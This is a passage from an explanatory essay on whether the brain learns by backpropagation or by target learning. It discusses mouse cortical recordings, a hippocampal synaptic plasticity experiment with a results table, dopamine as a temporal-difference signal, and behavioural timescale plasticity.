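The timing result has limits too. The gradients come from DINOv3's objective, and the brain may have a different one. The participants viewed photographs of ordinary things and perhaps had little to learn from them. Neither method can separate the layers of the cortex, let alone the dendrites of a cell. The study counts against a literal backward sweep in which gradients dominate the activity of one whole area after another. It doesn't test whether the brain holds errors as voltages in apical dendrites or sends them as changes in the share of bursts.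 Raugel and colleagues wrote that their findings do not contradict the theoretical feasibility of gradient-based learning in the brain.

### Does activity move to a new state during learning?

Target learning would also give P+ and P− neurons opposite signals, since their target activities lie in opposite directions. Target learning differs from backpropagation in how far the activity moves before the synapses change. In the small network, b1 moves from 2 to 1.33 when the output is fixed at its target and predictive coding settles. With a weak nudge of β = 0.01, which makes the method approximate backpropagation, b1 moves only to 1.91. Recordings might detect the larger shift if researchers could tell when the brain is learning.

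A group led by Benjamin Grewe in Zurich has looked for such a shift in mice, starting with single neurons. Their model of how calcium changes a pyramidal neuron's synapses predicted that input to the apical dendrite would raise the neuron's firing rate and guide changes in its basal synapses. *Biological evidence that the cortex does not implement backpropagation* (de Haan, 2024) reported that experiments on layer 5 neurons in slices of mouse prefrontal cortex confirmed these predictions. Feedback that raises firing alters the state of the network, as target learning requires. But in several of the circuits that approximate backpropagation, feedback also slightly shifts activity at the soma, so the size of the shift matters more than whether it occurs.

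To study whole populations of neurons, the group used recordings from the visual cortex of five mice. *Credit Assignment in Cortex* (Beumer, 2025), a master's thesis written with the group, describes the data. A mouse saw one of two images for two seconds and then a grey screen for 58 seconds, while a microscope recorded thousands of neurons. During the grey screen, the activity patterns evoked by the images sometimes reappeared spontaneously. Beumer treated these reactivations as the learning phase and the responses to the images as ordinary processing.

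Beumer first checked whether the responses changed in a coordinated way. If each neuron had only become quieter with repetition, the neurons that responded most strongly in the first five trials would have stayed near the top in the last five. Among the top fifth, the two rankings were negatively correlated instead. The reactivations helped predict how the responses to the images would change, and activity followed different dynamics in the two phases. de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* that population activity in the visual cortex matched target learning more closely than backpropagation. The group's preprint, *Challenging Backpropagation*, presents the work as the first direct experimental comparison of the two.

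The conclusion depends on treating reactivations as the moment when a target is present. A reactivation happens without an image, so its activity would differ from the response to an image under almost any theory. A network could also replay an old input and then apply a small backpropagated error to the replayed activity. It would then have two states but still learn by backpropagation. The mice had no task and received no reward, so there was no independent way to determine what a neuron's target should have been. Beumer also found that the effect of reactivations was much the same for both images, and suggested that they might carry a general teaching signal rather than a label for a particular image.

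If the interpretation is right, the data rule out models in which learning barely disturbs the activity, including weakly nudged equilibrium propagation, but not predictive coding with strong teaching signals or deep feedback control. The test also works only while there is something left to learn. Beumer pointed out that as the output error approaches zero, the target state approaches the ordinary one and the two rules make the same small changes.

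### What a synapse does when activity changes

All of these theories need synapses that respond to the teaching signal in the right direction. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, tested the rule behind O'Reilly's model:

change in weight = x⁺·y⁺ − x⁻·y⁻

Here x and y are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. The minus sign marks the first 100 milliseconds, which stand for the prediction, and the plus sign marks the next 100, which stand for the outcome. In ordinary Hebbian learning, a synapse changes according to how active the two neurons are together over the whole period.

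In slices of hippocampus from young mice, the researchers stimulated the incoming fibres at 25 or 50 pulses per second and injected a matching low or high current into the receiving neuron. Each 200-millisecond pattern ran ten times. Half an hour later, they measured the synapse's response to a test pulse and compared it with the response before the experiment. The second and third columns of the table show the results of the two rules if both neurons fire at the stated rates.

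| Rate in each half | Outcome minus prediction | Total joint activity | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | +1,875 | 3,125 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| 50, then 25 | −1,875 | 3,125 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 25 throughout | 0 | 1,250 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| 50 throughout | 0 | 5,000 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The synapses strengthened when activity rose and weakened when it fell, although total activity was the same in both cases. Constant high activity produced no significant change, whereas a rule based on total activity predicts that it would cause the most strengthening. Total activity alone therefore cannot determine the direction of change under these conditions. The result for constant low activity is less precise, and its average plus two standard errors is 1.42, the same as the value for rising activity.

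Jang and colleagues described the result as critical support for the hypothesis that the neocortex learns by backpropagation. But the experiment used the hippocampus, and the researchers imposed the rise or fall in activity themselves. It therefore shows how a synapse responds to a change in activity, not whether such a change in a living cortex reflects an error. The researchers always changed the sending and receiving neurons together, so the experiment can't show the effect of changing only one. The receiving neurons also often fired more slowly than intended. Equilibrium propagation uses the same difference of products, and target learning also strengthens a synapse when feedback raises the receiving neuron's activity, so the result doesn't distinguish between these theories.

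### Dopamine and credit over time

Animals can learn from a reward that comes much later, which neither a dendritic signal nor a 200-millisecond comparison explains. The best-known candidate explanation is dopamine. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have interpreted the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain as a temporal-difference error. In the earlier example with situations A, B and C, the value of C after three runs was 0.875. A reward of 1 would then give an error of 0.125, and no reward would give an error of −0.875. Dopamine neurons similarly fire strongly for an unexpected reward, respond less as the reward becomes predictable and pause when a predicted reward does not come.

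The dopamine signal helps with the question of when, but it doesn't identify which neurons were responsible. As Mark Harnett, who led the MIT study, put it, all the neurons and synapses "basically get only one signal". The P+ and P− neurons lay intermingled in the same small region, so a chemical spreading through it would have reached both groups alike. Dopamine could still have produced opposite effects if each neuron combined it with information of its own, such as a record of its recent activity. Francioni and colleagues considered dopamine a strong candidate for further study because earlier experiments had found that it plays a causal part in learning this kind of task. Their results therefore show that a uniform signal can't be the whole explanation, though it could be part of it.

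In the hippocampus, a single neuron can link events that are seconds apart. Many neurons in its CA1 region fire when an animal is in a particular place. A plateau potential, which is a long-lasting voltage change in the distal dendrites, can very quickly give a neuron such a preferred place by changing synapses that were active within a few seconds of it. For a mouse running at 25 centimetres per second, a synapse active two seconds before the plateau represents a place half a metre back. This process is called behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, and Galloni and colleagues imitated it in one of their learning rules. It can change a synapse without the two neurons firing within milliseconds of each other.

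The teaching signal and the signal being learned arrive by separate routes. Jang and colleagues explained that input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area, triggers the plateaus and so trains the synapses that carry input from the CA3 region. The entorhinal input can represent cues that predict a reward, which would explain why many CA1 neurons fire most in rewarded places. Researchers have recently described a similar mechanism in layer 5 neurons of the neocortex.

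Each plateau occurs in a particular neuron, so plateaus could in principle give each neuron its own teaching signal. A reward cue alone would not be enough, because the input would also have to reflect what the neuron contributes to the animal's success. Jang and colleagues identified this plasticity with the fast process in O'Reilly's account, which tunes output neurons and leaves the internal features to slower learning. The hippocampal findings fit that division, but they would also fit a plateau signal that trains hidden neurons directly.
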